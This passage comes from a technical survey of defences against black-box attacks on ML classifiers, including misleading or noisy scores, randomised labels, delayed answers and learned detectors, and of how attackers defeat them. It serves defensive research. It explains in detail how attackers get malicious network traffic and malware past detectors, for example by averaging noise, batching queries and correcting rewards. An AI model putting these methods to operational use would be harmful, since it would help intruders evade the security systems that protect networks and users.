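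This also weakens the paper's reason for preferring a fixed rule. If the choice between the branches were random, an attacker could repeat a query to see both values, then minimise the larger one, which always rises and falls with the true margin. But the fixed rule reveals the branch without any repeated queries. The two versions did about equally well in the tests because none of the attackers repeated queries.

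The theory covers only the random version. Suppose each answer comes from the upper branch with probability p, the starting margin is at least τ, and no step changes the true margin by ε or more. Then an ordinary search succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

even with unlimited queries. For p = ½ and τ = 6, this is 0.05% if ε = 0.5 but 25% if ε = 2. The ordinary attack succeeded on about 28% of pictures in the experiment, so many of its steps were probably large, or many pictures started with a margin below 6.

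A second result is that an attacker who switches direction must do so at least 2⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋p(1 − p) times on average, which is five times for ε = 0.5. The attacker in the tests switched after 23 failures, so five switches would take about 115 tries, a small part of the budget. The defence did much better than this in practice, which the paper attributes to the proof's assumption of an ideal attacker.

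### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and Dashed Line Defense only control how the displayed margin depends on the true one. Javeri and colleagues try to control the direction in which the displayed scores lead the attacker through the space of inputs. If f is the true margin between the top two probabilities and f̃ the displayed one, their Gradient Confusion Defense chooses the returned probabilities p̃ to

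minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to Σ|pₖ − p̃ₖ| ≤ ξ.

The inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The limit ξ, set to 0.5, is meant to keep the scores useful.

The problem is circular because the defender needs the displayed gradient to choose the scores that determine it. Javeri and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the altered logits respond to changes in the input just as the original ones do. If J is the matrix of those responses, the ideal gradient of f̃ with respect to the logits is −JᵀJ∇f, where ∇f is also taken with respect to the logits. A numerical optimiser searches for probabilities whose gradient is as close to this as possible. The defence then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and, in rare cases, adjusts two of them to restore the top label. The defence needs access to the model's internals and increases computing time by about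 15%.

The assumption is doubtful, since two functions can have similar values and opposite slopes, and AAA relies on this. It also rules out the intended effect for a detector with two classes, where the formulas give a true gradient of 2p₁p₂ · (1, −1) with respect to the logits and a displayed gradient of 2p̃₁p̃₂ · (1, −1). These always point the same way, so the optimiser can make the displayed slope flatter but cannot change its direction.

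On image classifiers with many classes, Gradient Confusion worked well against ordinary attacks limited to 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of pictures against Gradient Confusion, 43% against sine AAA, 47% against random logit scaling and 99% with no defence. SignHunter's success rates, in the same order, were 15%, 32%, 21% and 99%. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, AAA did better than Gradient Confusion against both attacks. Square Attack succeeded on 27% of pictures against AAA and 34% against Gradient Confusion, and SignHunter succeeded on 15% and 21%.

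### What the Gradient Confusion theorems establish

Javeri and colleagues prove one theorem about attacks that estimate a gradient. It describes a defender who flips a biased coin for each query and returns the true score with probability p and the misleading score otherwise. After T steps, the averages over the attack satisfy

p · avg‖∇f‖² + (1 − p) · avg⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ ≤ C(p)/√T.

The theorem assumes that f and f̃ have limited steepness, that they differ by at most a small constant everywhere, and that the attacker uses a small enough μ and a constant step size. Strictly speaking, the theorem uses the gradients of smoothed versions of f and f̃.

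The actual defence involves no coin, but the proof needs one. The true answers bring ‖∇f‖², the usual measure of convergence, into the inequality, and dividing by p then isolates it:

avg‖∇f‖² ≤ C(p)/(p√T) − ((1 − p)/p) · avg⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩.

If the inner product is negative, the right-hand side grows without limit as p approaches zero. For this reason, Javeri and colleagues set p = 0, which gives the deterministic defence. At p = 0, however, the division is impossible, and the original inequality no longer contains ‖∇f‖². It then limits how well the two gradients align but does not show whether the attack converges. Even for small positive p, the right-hand side is an upper bound, like the one for Random Noise Defense, so a large value does not show that the attack fails.

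The argument also holds only if the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, and the reported angles are smaller. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees during an attack, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. On ten ImageNet pictures, the reported angles ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. A small step 28 degrees away from the best direction still makes 88% of the progress of a step in that direction.

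The theorem for random search is more useful, because it gives a lower bound on the attacker's errors and still applies at p = 0. For a random direction, the displayed comparison has the wrong sign with probability at least

θ/π − (μd/√(2π)) · (K/‖∇f‖ + K̃/‖∇f̃‖),

where θ is the angle between the gradients, and K and K̃ limit how quickly they change. The first term is 16% at 28 degrees and 28% at 50 degrees. Input noise as large as the attacker's step causes about as many errors, at 30%, but repeating queries reduces those. The second term grows with the number of dimensions d, which is 150,528 for a standard ImageNet picture. At 50 degrees, the bound is above zero only if μ times the bracket is below about 0.000005, so for realistic steps it may guarantee nothing.

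Error rates of 16% to 28% would slow a random search but not stop it, so the results seem better explained by the attack getting stuck. Successful Square attacks on the defended CIFAR-10 network took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended one, so the attack either succeeded almost at once or seems to have stalled. The returned scores can jump from one input to the next, which can produce a deceptively low margin.

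### Tests with adaptive attackers

Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer, one that averaged ten repeats of each query and the Pendulum attack. Against Gradient Confusion, the averaging attack succeeded on 24% of pictures and Pendulum on 30%. The more successful of the two reached 41% against AAA and 36% against random logit scaling, so Gradient Confusion was the most effective of the three defenses in this comparison.

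However, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 34% of pictures against Gradient Confusion on the same network, so both adaptations made the attack worse. Averaging was bound to weaken it, since nine of every ten queries gave the attacker no new information. If 34% is the defence's worst case, its lead over random logit scaling shrinks to about two percentage points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 pictures. Both adaptations were designed for other defences, and nobody appears to have published an attack aimed at Gradient Confusion.

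### Attackers who ignore the scores, and users who need them

All three defences leave every label unchanged, so they do nothing against an attacker who uses only labels, as Chen and colleagues and *Dashed Line Defense* both say. At best, misleading scores force an attacker to switch from a score-based attack to a decision-based one. Returning only labels has the same effect, takes no extra computation and leaves no distorted scores to decode. Misleading scores are therefore worth using only if honest users need scores and the altered ones are good enough for them.

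AAA's misleading scores are the easiest to justify because AAA improved calibration. But calibration is an average over many items, so individual scores can still be wrong or in the wrong order. The problem is worse with two classes, where the margin alone determines the confidence. A margin of 5 means 99.3% and a margin of 1 means 73%, so a malware detector that applied linear AAA in full would swap the two. An analyst who reviewed flagged files in order of score would then start with the doubtful ones. Dashed Line Defense would report confidences of 65% and 99% for two nearly identical files whose true confidences were 98.2% and 98.0%.

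Gradient Confusion distorts the scores more than the other defences. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per picture, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise of 0.01. The average and the largest total, 1.25, both exceed the defence's own limit of 0.5, probably because it rescales the scores and repairs labels after the optimiser has applied the limit.

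### The same idea against model copying

Defenders also change scores deterministically to hinder copiers, who train a surrogate model (the student) on the answers of the target (the teacher). The defence in *ADS-C* multiplies each class probability by e^(λΔ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where λ is the strength of the defence and Δ estimates how much worse a student would perform if it learned to give that class a slightly higher probability. The defender computes Δ from two slightly different versions of a small stand-in student.

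The defence lowers λ for inputs where the full strength would change the top label. If another class is below the top class by a gap g in log-probability, and Δ narrows that gap at a rate c per unit of λ, the largest allowed λ is (g − m)/c, where m is a safety margin of 0.05. For a gap of 3 and a rate of 4, this is about 0.74. The defence uses the smallest such limit across all classes for which Δ narrows the gap.

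The table shows the accuracy of students trained on 50,000 queries for the CIFAR collections and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Pictures | True scores | Altered scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 34.5% | – |

The teacher's accuracy did not change. Without the limit on λ, it would have fallen by 22 to 33 points for the same damage to the student. The defence harms copiers who use the scores, but it does not prevent copying, because a copier who ignores the scores does as well as one who gets the true scores. The CIFAR-10 teacher gives its top class a probability above 0.99999 on at least half of the pictures, so its true scores add almost nothing to the label.

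To hurt a label-only copier, the defender has to give some wrong labels. *ADS-C* tests this by lifting the limit for a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, the label-only student's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, while the teacher's fell by 6.4 points. Even when every label is right, the distorted probabilities harm honest users who need the full set. The paper measures this distortion on CIFAR-100 as a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.8 to 0.9, where zero means identical distributions.

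### When attacker and defender both learn

A defender could mislead label-only attackers with much less harm to other users by giving wrong labels only to the attackers. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Markov Games*, argue that stopping HopSkipJump requires both false labels and some memory of earlier queries, since the attack converges if every answer is true. Their defence therefore returns the second most likely class for any query that resembles the last one it classified as part of an attack, so its answer to a given input can change. A neural network measures the resemblance, and the defender adjusts how similar a query must be to trigger this response.

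The defender uses reinforcement learning to set the similarity threshold for each query. The attacker uses it to tune the attack's settings, such as HopSkipJump's step size and number of probes. In the harder tests, the attacker also learns how to transform pictures to hide their similarity. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used two label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and a random search called BAGS. Each attack targeted a particular wrong class, could make up to 5,000 queries, and counted as a success if the total change had a length of at most 3. The table gives success rates over 100 attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

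| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed threshold | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed threshold | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best run for attacker | 5% | 23% |
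| Learning | Learning, best run for defender | 0% | 1% |

A fixed-threshold defence holds HopSkipJump to a 7% success rate, but the rate rises to 85% once the attacker adapts. A defender that also learns regains most of the protection, though the result depends on which side trained last. On MNIST, attackers that trained last, against a frozen defence, succeeded 39% of the time with BAGS and 36% with HopSkipJump. The learned defence is also weak against some attacks it did not train on. An existing version of HopSkipJump that tunes itself to the defence's reactions succeeded in 50% of attacks on CIFAR-10, and in 5% after the defender retrained against it.

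False labels reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about 0.3 points from 91.7%. That loss is very small, but the harmless queries were unrelated test pictures with added noise, so the result does not cover honest users who submit many similar pictures.

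## Attackers that train a policy or a copy of the detector

Attacks such as HopSkipJump and Square Attack work on one input at a time, so a single wrong answer can misdirect them. Other attackers learn from many inputs, some by using reinforcement learning to train a policy that works on any malicious item and others by training a copy of the detector. Each answer then has little influence on what the attacker learns, and wrong answers about different inputs can cancel out even if the attacker never repeats a query. The evidence comes from intrusion detectors, malware detectors, image classifiers and some small security datasets.

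### Why wrong answers cancel out

Suppose an attacker gets a reward of 1 when an item evades the detector and 0 when it fails, and the detector flips each answer with probability ε. If a certain kind of change works with probability p, its average reward is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If each answer is wrong with probability ε, a choice's average reward changes from p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so the differences between choices are multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% wrong answers, a change that works 60% of the time has an average reward of 0.54, and one that works 40% of the time has an average reward of 0.46. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08, but the better choice still has the higher average reward, as it does for any ε below one half.

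An attacker needs more queries to detect a smaller gap between the success rates of two choices. If both choices work about half the time, a flip rate of ε multiplies the number of queries by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for flipped labels in a boundary search. This factor is about 2 at a flip rate of 15% and about 6 at 30%.

Noise hinders the attacker more when evasions are rare. If one change works 4% of the time and another 2%, flipping 5% of answers roughly triples the number of queries needed to tell them apart, while the formula gives only a 23% increase. For the change that works 2% of the time, 72% of the reported successes are false. Noise should therefore do the most harm early in training, before the policy has learned to evade.

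Fixed noise that depends on the exact input does not prevent this kind of averaging, because the attacker never needs to repeat an input.

### Correcting the reward

An attacker who ignores the noise can still learn the wrong policy if changes or queries carry a penalty. Suppose evasion is worth 1, and one more change raises the chance of evasion by 10 percentage points but carries a penalty of 0.05. The change is worth making, but if 30% of the answers are wrong, the gain appears to be only 0.04, so the attacker learns to stop too early.

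Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give a correction for learners who know the error rates. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a flip rate of ε, the learner replaces

- a reported success with (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε);
- a reported failure with −ε/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.3, the corrected rewards are 1.75 for a reported success and −0.75 for a reported failure. A true success earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average, and a true failure earns 0. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, still converges to the best policy with these rewards. The correction makes individual rewards more variable, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

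On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were wrong. These tests did not involve classifiers, but they suggest that an attacker who ignores noise may lose much more than one who corrects for it.

The correction assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward, not on the situation. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that any learner can fail if it knows nothing about how the rewards are corrupted. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' defence violates the correction's assumption because it gives false answers only to queries that resemble an attack. The attacker also has to estimate the error rates, and Wang and colleagues' method for this uses repeated observations of the same situation.

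### Wrong feedback from intrusion detectors

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from a security model. It presents NetMasquerade, an attack designed to get malicious network traffic past intrusion detectors. The attack trains a policy using only whether the detector lets a flow of packets through or blocks it. Before contacting the target, the attacker spends about 75 hours training a model of ordinary traffic on public recordings. Learning from the target's feedback then takes about an hour.

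With correct feedback, NetMasquerade got 98.8% of malicious flows past Whisper, a detector that analyses traffic patterns by their frequencies, and 97.8% past a recurrent neural network. These are averages over twelve kinds of malicious traffic. Liu and colleagues then trained the attack against the same two detectors with feedback that was wrong 5%, 15% or 30% of the time. At 5%, the success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. At 30%, they report a gradual decline rather than a collapse.

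The noise mainly made learning slower and less stable, with larger fluctuations in the policy's estimates of future reward. Liu and colleagues say that longer exploration can still raise the success rate. This fits the calculation above, in which noise increases the number of queries but the better choice still scores higher.

NetMasquerade's reward may also make it less sensitive to noise than an attack with a reward of 0 or 1. The reward for each change to a flow is the increase in the share of packets that get through, minus some penalties. If one answer in the middle of an attempt is too favourable, the reward for that change is too high and the reward for the next is too low by the same amount. Most of the error then cancels out, unless the false success ends the attempt.

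### A limited number of queries

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues limited the number of queries but kept the feedback correct. Against NetBeacon, a detector that runs decision trees on network switches, the attack reached the following shares of its final success rate, averaged over three datasets:

| Queries | Share of final success rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 35.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% |

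Training usually converged after 1,000 to 2,000 queries, though some cases, such as spam traffic against the recurrent network, could need more. The policy also came to need fewer queries per flow, because each change to a flow uses one query and the average number of changes per flow fell sharply during training.

Liu and colleagues did not combine noise with a query limit, but the two results suggest what would happen. If noise multiplies the number of queries by 1/(1 − 2ε)², then 1,000 noisy queries teach the attacker as much as this many correct ones:

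- about 810 at a flip rate of 5%;
- about 490 at 15%;
- about 160 at 30%.

With a limit of 1,000 queries, the attack would reach about 70% of its final success rate if 15% of the answers were wrong, and about a third if 30% were wrong. Without a limit, the attacker would need roughly 6,000 to 12,000 queries at 30%. Liu and colleagues put the normal load of a single data-centre server at about 500 flows per second, so 12,000 queries equal about 24 seconds of its traffic. The attack estimates are rough because the formula describes a choice between two options, not the training of a neural network.

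An intrusion detector can give wrong feedback of this kind only by acting on it. It has to let a malicious flow through to make the attacker believe the flow evaded detection, and it has to block a harmless-looking flow to make it seem suspicious. A detector that did this to each flow with a probability of 5% would block one ordinary flow in twenty, and the attack would still succeed more than nine times in ten.

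Noise also has to reach the attacker during training to disrupt its learning. Once NetMasquerade has trained a policy, it uses its own estimate of future reward to decide when a flow is ready, so it needs no more answers from the target. Randomising answers after that would not disrupt the learning, though changing the detector itself could make the policy out of date. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, randomising the detector's design or parameters while it runs, so that the attacker has to learn against many models at once.

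### Random confidence values

Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that noise can even help an attacker who learns. They trained a policy with PPO to fool three image classifiers that recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. The policy changed one pixel at a time, up to 32 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture. It lost a point for every change, gained ten for fooling the classifier and lost ten for failing. Besides the picture itself, the attacker saw one of four kinds of feedback:

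- the label alone;
- the label and the true confidence in every class;
- the label and the true confidence in that label only;
- the label, its true confidence, and random values for all the other classes.

The defence used random values, drawn anew for each query. Early in training, the attackers who saw only true confidence values did better than the others. After about 24 hours, the success rates for all four kinds of feedback were within one or two percentage points of each other on each classifier. The rates were about 74% on ResNet18, 73% on MobileNetV2 and 83% on DenseNet121. They count every attempt since the start of training, including the early failures.

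The attacker did best with the random values on four kinds of sign for MobileNetV2, two for ResNet18 and one for DenseNet121. Bakos and colleagues counted a kind of feedback as best if it beat all the others by at least one percentage point. In the most extreme case, on MobileNetV2, the random values raised the success rate by up to 30 points compared with the label alone, and by 16 or 17 points compared with the other two kinds of feedback. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as a form of training for the attacker, especially on signs whose pictures are hard to make out.

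The experiment gives little support for the broader claim that learning attackers overcome noise. The reward depended only on the label, which was always correct, so the noise affected only extra information that the policy could learn to ignore. It is therefore unsurprising that the success rates converged, and the result doesn't show how an attacker would perform if its rewards were wrong.

The evidence that noise helps the attacker is weaker still. The random values add no information to the label and its confidence, so any advantage from seeing them must come from the training process. They might have made the policy explore more, as Wang and colleagues also suspect happened in some of their own results, but the difference could also be due to chance. Two training runs of the same reinforcement learner can produce quite different policies, and Bakos and colleagues used one fixed random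 seed and report no repeated runs. They also made 129 comparisons, one for each pairing of three classifiers with 43 kinds of sign, so a few large differences could easily occur by chance.

In their other results, on DenseNet121, the attacker who saw only the label did best on ten kinds of sign, even though every other attacker saw the label too. More information can't make an ideal attacker worse, so these differences also reflect how well each run happened to go. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the 30-point gain is real.

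### Copies trained on wrong labels

Random errors also cancel out when an attacker trains a copy of a detector. If the detector flips its labels with probability ε, the noisy label is "malicious" with probability 1 − ε on the malicious side of the boundary and ε on the benign side. The more common label still changes at the true boundary, so a copy trained on enough examples can learn where the boundary is.

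*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) works out the cost for classifiers with two labels. An attacker who could copy the model with q queries can send each query several times and take the majority label. The total number of queries is then at most

8q · ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²,

where ρ is the highest flip rate for any input and 2δ is the accepted chance of failure. For linear classifiers, which have a flat boundary, a better algorithm avoids the logarithm.

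The paper tested this on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs. Copying it almost exactly took 900 queries without noise and 36,546 queries when the classifier flipped 40% of its labels. This is about a 40-fold increase, compared with the 25-fold increase given by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², but the two attacks used different algorithms. The noisy attack cost $3.65 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, and that much noise would make the classifier nearly useless to everyone else.

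The defender does better by concentrating the errors near the boundary. The paper also tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that draws a new linear classifier for every query from a set of similar, accurate ones. These classifiers agree on most inputs but disagree near the boundary, where the label is nearly random. Attackers who choose the most informative queries send most of them there, and the two such algorithms in the paper failed to copy the model.

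A cruder attack succeeded. The attacker sends random inputs x₁ to x_m, gets labels y₁ to y_m of +1 or −1, and adds up the products:

v = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The direction of v estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The wrong labels do little harm because they mostly belong to inputs near the boundary, which have only a small component in that direction. The attack needed at most 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1, or an angle of about 6 degrees, which is probably small enough for evasion. It needed about 10 million for an error of 0.001. At the same price, these attacks would cost $1 and $1,000. The queries do not depend on earlier answers, so the attacker can send them all at once, which would help if the answers arrived late.

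This attack works because the boundary is flat. A neural network has a curved boundary, and a flexible copy can memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* does not test noise on such models.

If the defender chooses wrong labels to mislead the copy, as in the *ADS-C* experiment, the errors would not cancel out the way random ones do.

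### Random answers where the detector is unsure

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar defence on five datasets: phishing websites, mouse movements of people and bots, two pairs of handwritten digits and an artificial set. The detector combines 50 linear classifiers, each trained on half of the features. It uses the share of votes as a probability, so an item that 80% of the classifiers accept has an 80% chance of getting through. Its answers are therefore random only where the classifiers disagree.

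One attack sends exploratory queries, keeps the inputs that the detector accepts, and generates similar ones, without training a full copy of the detector. It succeeded about 97% of the time against a detector without randomness. Randomising the same detector's answers lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, because the attacker built on inputs that the detector had accepted only by chance.

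To recover, the attacker sent every exploratory input five times and kept only those that the detector accepted each time. An input with a 50% chance of acceptance passes this test 3% of the time, and one with a 95% chance passes 77% of the time. The success rate then rose by 16.7 points, to 5.1 points below the rate without randomness. The figures do not add up exactly, perhaps because Sethi and colleagues compared the results with two different detectors. The defence therefore made the attacker send five times as many exploratory queries but gave little lasting protection.

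Sethi and colleagues also describe an attacker who fits 50 linear classifiers to the detector's answers to the exploratory queries and discards the inputs on which the classifiers disagree. The success rate rose to 99.9% against the detector without randomness. Filtering inputs this way might replace the five repeats against a randomised detector, because it uses the answers to many different inputs to judge each one. They chose settings that should make this attacker less sensitive to noisy answers, but they report no test of it against the randomised detector.

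### Copying a malware detector

An attacker can copy a malware detector that returns only labels. In *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, Ali and Eshete (2020) copied two Windows malware detectors: a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and a set of decision trees that uses features extracted from the program. The attacker knew neither the features nor the training data. Each copy agreed with its target on about 90% of programs that neither had seen in training.

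Some of the target's labels were wrong, but Ali and Eshete kept them because the attacker wants to learn the detector's boundary, not which programs are really malicious. If the detector always mistakes a certain kind of malware for legitimate software and the copy reproduces this mistake, the attacker can exploit it.

Random errors, by contrast, carry no information about the boundary, and they also make a copy look worse than it is. If the copy agrees with the detector's true verdict 90% of the time and the detector randomly flips 10% of its answers, the attacker will measure only 82% agreement. An attacker who knows the flip rate can correct for this. Both detectors that Ali and Eshete copied gave repeatable answers, so their 90% agreement does not show how well a copy trained on noisy answers would do.

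### Rationing queries

Recent malware research has focused on using fewer queries. In REPLICANT, McFadden and colleagues' attack on Android malware detectors, one part of the policy decides whether to query the target and another decides what to change. Early in training, most queries end in detection and a penalty, so the policy could learn never to query at all. To prevent this, training forces a query every ten steps without a penalty.

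McFadden and colleagues compared the policy with one that made both decisions at random. Within 20 queries, the random policy got 59.4% of samples past the target, about 19 percentage points less than the trained policy, and used three more queries on average. The difference was much larger against a detector that was also trained by reinforcement learning. When the attacker practised on a stand-in of the same design, the random policy succeeded 16.8% of the time and the trained policy 90.2%. Reusing a policy trained on a stand-in also had a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than reusing samples that had already evaded the stand-in.

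None of the study's five research questions concerns random or wrong answers. Unlike NetMasquerade, REPLICANT trains on a stand-in for the target, so noise in the target's answers could affect it only during the attack. Even then, the policy chooses its next change based on the sample's current state, not earlier answers, so a false "malicious" leads the attacker to make one more change and one more query.

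A false "benign" ends the attempt. The attacker succeeds by luck if that verdict decides whether the malware gets in, but stops too soon if they are only testing the sample on a scanner before using it elsewhere. If a sample would truly evade on its seventh query, a 5% flip rate gives a 26% chance of a false "benign" in the first six. The attacker could catch most of these errors by sending the same sample again, unless the scanner stores its verdicts. REPLICANT can't do this as designed, because it only queries again after changing the sample.

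## Delayed answers and delayed enforcement

A defender can also return correct answers late. A late answer contains no error to average away or decode, but the delay means the attacker can adjust the attack less often. The defender may also have replaced the model by the time the answer arrives, and if the answer is a ban, the attacker may not know which action caused it. The evidence on delay, unlike that on noise, consists of theorems about idealised learners and reports by people who ran the defences of large online services.

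### Rounds take time, queries need not

In an adaptive round, the attacker sends a batch of queries together and must wait for the answers before choosing the next batch. Delay lengthens each round, however many queries it contains. The table shows how long 10,000 queries take if the service can process a whole batch at once.

| How the attacker sends them | Answers after 50 milliseconds | Answers after one day |
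|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 8 minutes | 27 years |
| 100 rounds of 100 | 5 seconds | 100 days |
| All at once | 50 milliseconds | 1 day |

A one-day delay stops an attacker who must see each answer before sending the next query, but only slows one who can work in batches. A defender who retrains the detector every week changes it 14 times in 100 days.

Several of the attacks described earlier already work in batches. NES needed an average of 280 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, at about 30 per step, or about nine rounds, so with a one-day delay it would take about nine days. REPLICANT, the trained policy that evades Android malware detectors, might need only one round. Because it uses the detector's answers only to know when to stop, an attacker could prepare all 20 versions in advance and submit them together.

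HopSkipJump depends more on earlier answers. In 32 steps it sends about 13,000 queries, most of them in large batches, but each step also includes a binary search and a few trials of the step size. If the search takes ten queries and the trials take three, the attack needs about 450 rounds. The attacker can shorten the search by testing 31 evenly spaced points at once, which narrows the line to one thirty-second of its length, so two rounds replace ten. If the attacker also tries all the step sizes together, the attack needs about 130 rounds and adds fewer than 2,000 queries.

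Square Attack sends one query at a time because each change builds on the last successful one. An attacker could instead send 100 different changes to the same picture at once and keep the best. If 5% of changes help, a batch of 100 will include at least one improvement 99% of the time, so nearly every round yields one. Single queries would take 20 rounds on average to find an improvement. In this example, batches make the attack about 20 times faster under delay but use five times as many queries.

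Batches also prevent the attacker from stopping early. REPLICANT used 7.4 queries on average because it stopped at the first success, and would send 20 if it had to submit them together. This matters if flagged queries carry a penalty. More accounts let an attacker send larger batches, but the answers arrive no sooner, so extra accounts help less against delay than against a limit on queries per account.

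Delaying only the ban can help the attacker. In the earlier example of the social network X, an attacker who loses an account after ten flagged posts needs about 95 accounts for one HopSkipJump attack. If X blocked each bad post immediately but waited a day to suspend the account, the attacker would still see every label and could make all 1,752 queries from one account, within its daily limit of 2,400 posts.

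### Learning from late answers

In online learning, a learner makes a series of choices and gets feedback on each. Researchers have measured the effect of delayed feedback by how much it increases regret, the total reward the learner misses compared with the best single choice in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that this increase depends on whether the rewards follow a fixed pattern.

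In the adversarial case, the rewards can change in any way. If every answer arrives τ steps late, the learner can run τ + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in turn. Each copy has its answer before its next turn, but it learns from only a fraction of the data. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over n steps is at most c√n, the regret with delay is at most

(τ + 1) · c√(n/(τ + 1)) = c√((τ + 1)n).

A delay of 99 steps therefore multiplies the bound by ten.

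In the stochastic case, each choice has a fixed average reward, and delay only adds to the regret. For each choice, the extra regret is at most the number of missing answers multiplied by how much worse that choice is than the best one. Suppose an attacker can choose between a change that evades the detector 60% of the time and one that evades it 40% of the time. With a delay of 99 steps, the attacker loses at most about 20 more evasions, however long the attack lasts. Delay therefore causes mostly a one-off loss if the detector stays the same.

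These are upper bounds on regret. Joulani and colleagues believe the bounds describe the real difference between the two cases, but say they have matching lower bounds only for learners who see the reward of every possible choice. An attacker sees only the result of the query it sent.

Bandit convex optimisation is closer to a score-based attack. The learner picks a point in a space of k dimensions and sees only the value of a convex function there. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, also cover learners who see two values per step, as an attacker does when comparing two scores. Leaving out constants, they bound the regret after T steps by

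√d_tot + √(Tk),

where d_tot is the sum of all the delays, counted in steps. If every answer is d steps late, d_tot is about dT, so the delay matters less than the number of dimensions until d exceeds k, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who sends 100 pairs of queries a day and waits a day for the answers has a delay of about 100 steps, which adds less than a fifth to the bound. The attack still takes as many days as before to send its queries, but it needs few extra ones.

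A defender who delays only a few answers gains even less. The bound in *Improved Regret for Bandit Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2024) contains √(dT), where d is the longest delay and T is the number of queries. If one answer out of 10,000 is 10,000 steps late and the rest are immediate, this term is 10,000, whereas √d_tot, which depends on the sum of the delays, is 100. Ryabchenko and colleagues further reduce the regret caused by delay by letting the learner skip answers that take exceptionally long.

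These results apply only partly to evasion. Regret counts every unsuccessful query, which suits an attacker who is penalized for each flagged one, but an attacker who wants a single evading input cares only about the best input found. For a fixed convex function, low regret also means the average of the learner's points is nearly optimal, but a classifier's score is not convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply. If the detector changes, even the comparison with the best single choice is much less useful, because there may be no input that evades every version.

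The theorems also assume that delays do not depend on the learner's choices, although Joulani and colleagues allow this dependence in the stochastic case. A defender could break this assumption by delaying only the answers to suspicious queries. In these models, each answer also identifies the query it belongs to. A late malware verdict usually does this too, but a ban often doesn't identify the query that triggered it.

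### How far parallel queries can replace rounds

If an attacker can send very large batches, delay hinders only the steps that truly depend on earlier answers. Mathematicians have studied how many such steps an optimiser needs. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, call an algorithm r-adaptive if it works in r rounds and chooses each query without knowing the other answers from the same round. They consider convex functions that may have sharp corners, and allow any number of queries per round that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions n. For every algorithm, there is a function on which the error after r rounds is at least

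GD · [1/(2√(r + 1)) − (r + ½) log n/√n],

where G limits the steepness of the function and D is the width of the search region. While the first term dominates, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, however large the batches. A standard method that gets one gradient per round already does this well.

The proof uses a function whose value is the maximum of several pieces, each with its own hidden pattern. Until the algorithm has learned one piece's pattern, that piece hides the next, so extra queries in the same round reveal almost nothing about later patterns. Nemirovski proved a similar result in 1994 for a search region of a different shape. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) extends such limits to many other settings.

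The formula guarantees little at the size of real pictures. With natural logarithms, it is positive only for up to five rounds when n = 150,528, the size of a standard ImageNet picture, and only for one round when n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. The theorem therefore cannot show that an attack on such pictures needs dozens of rounds.

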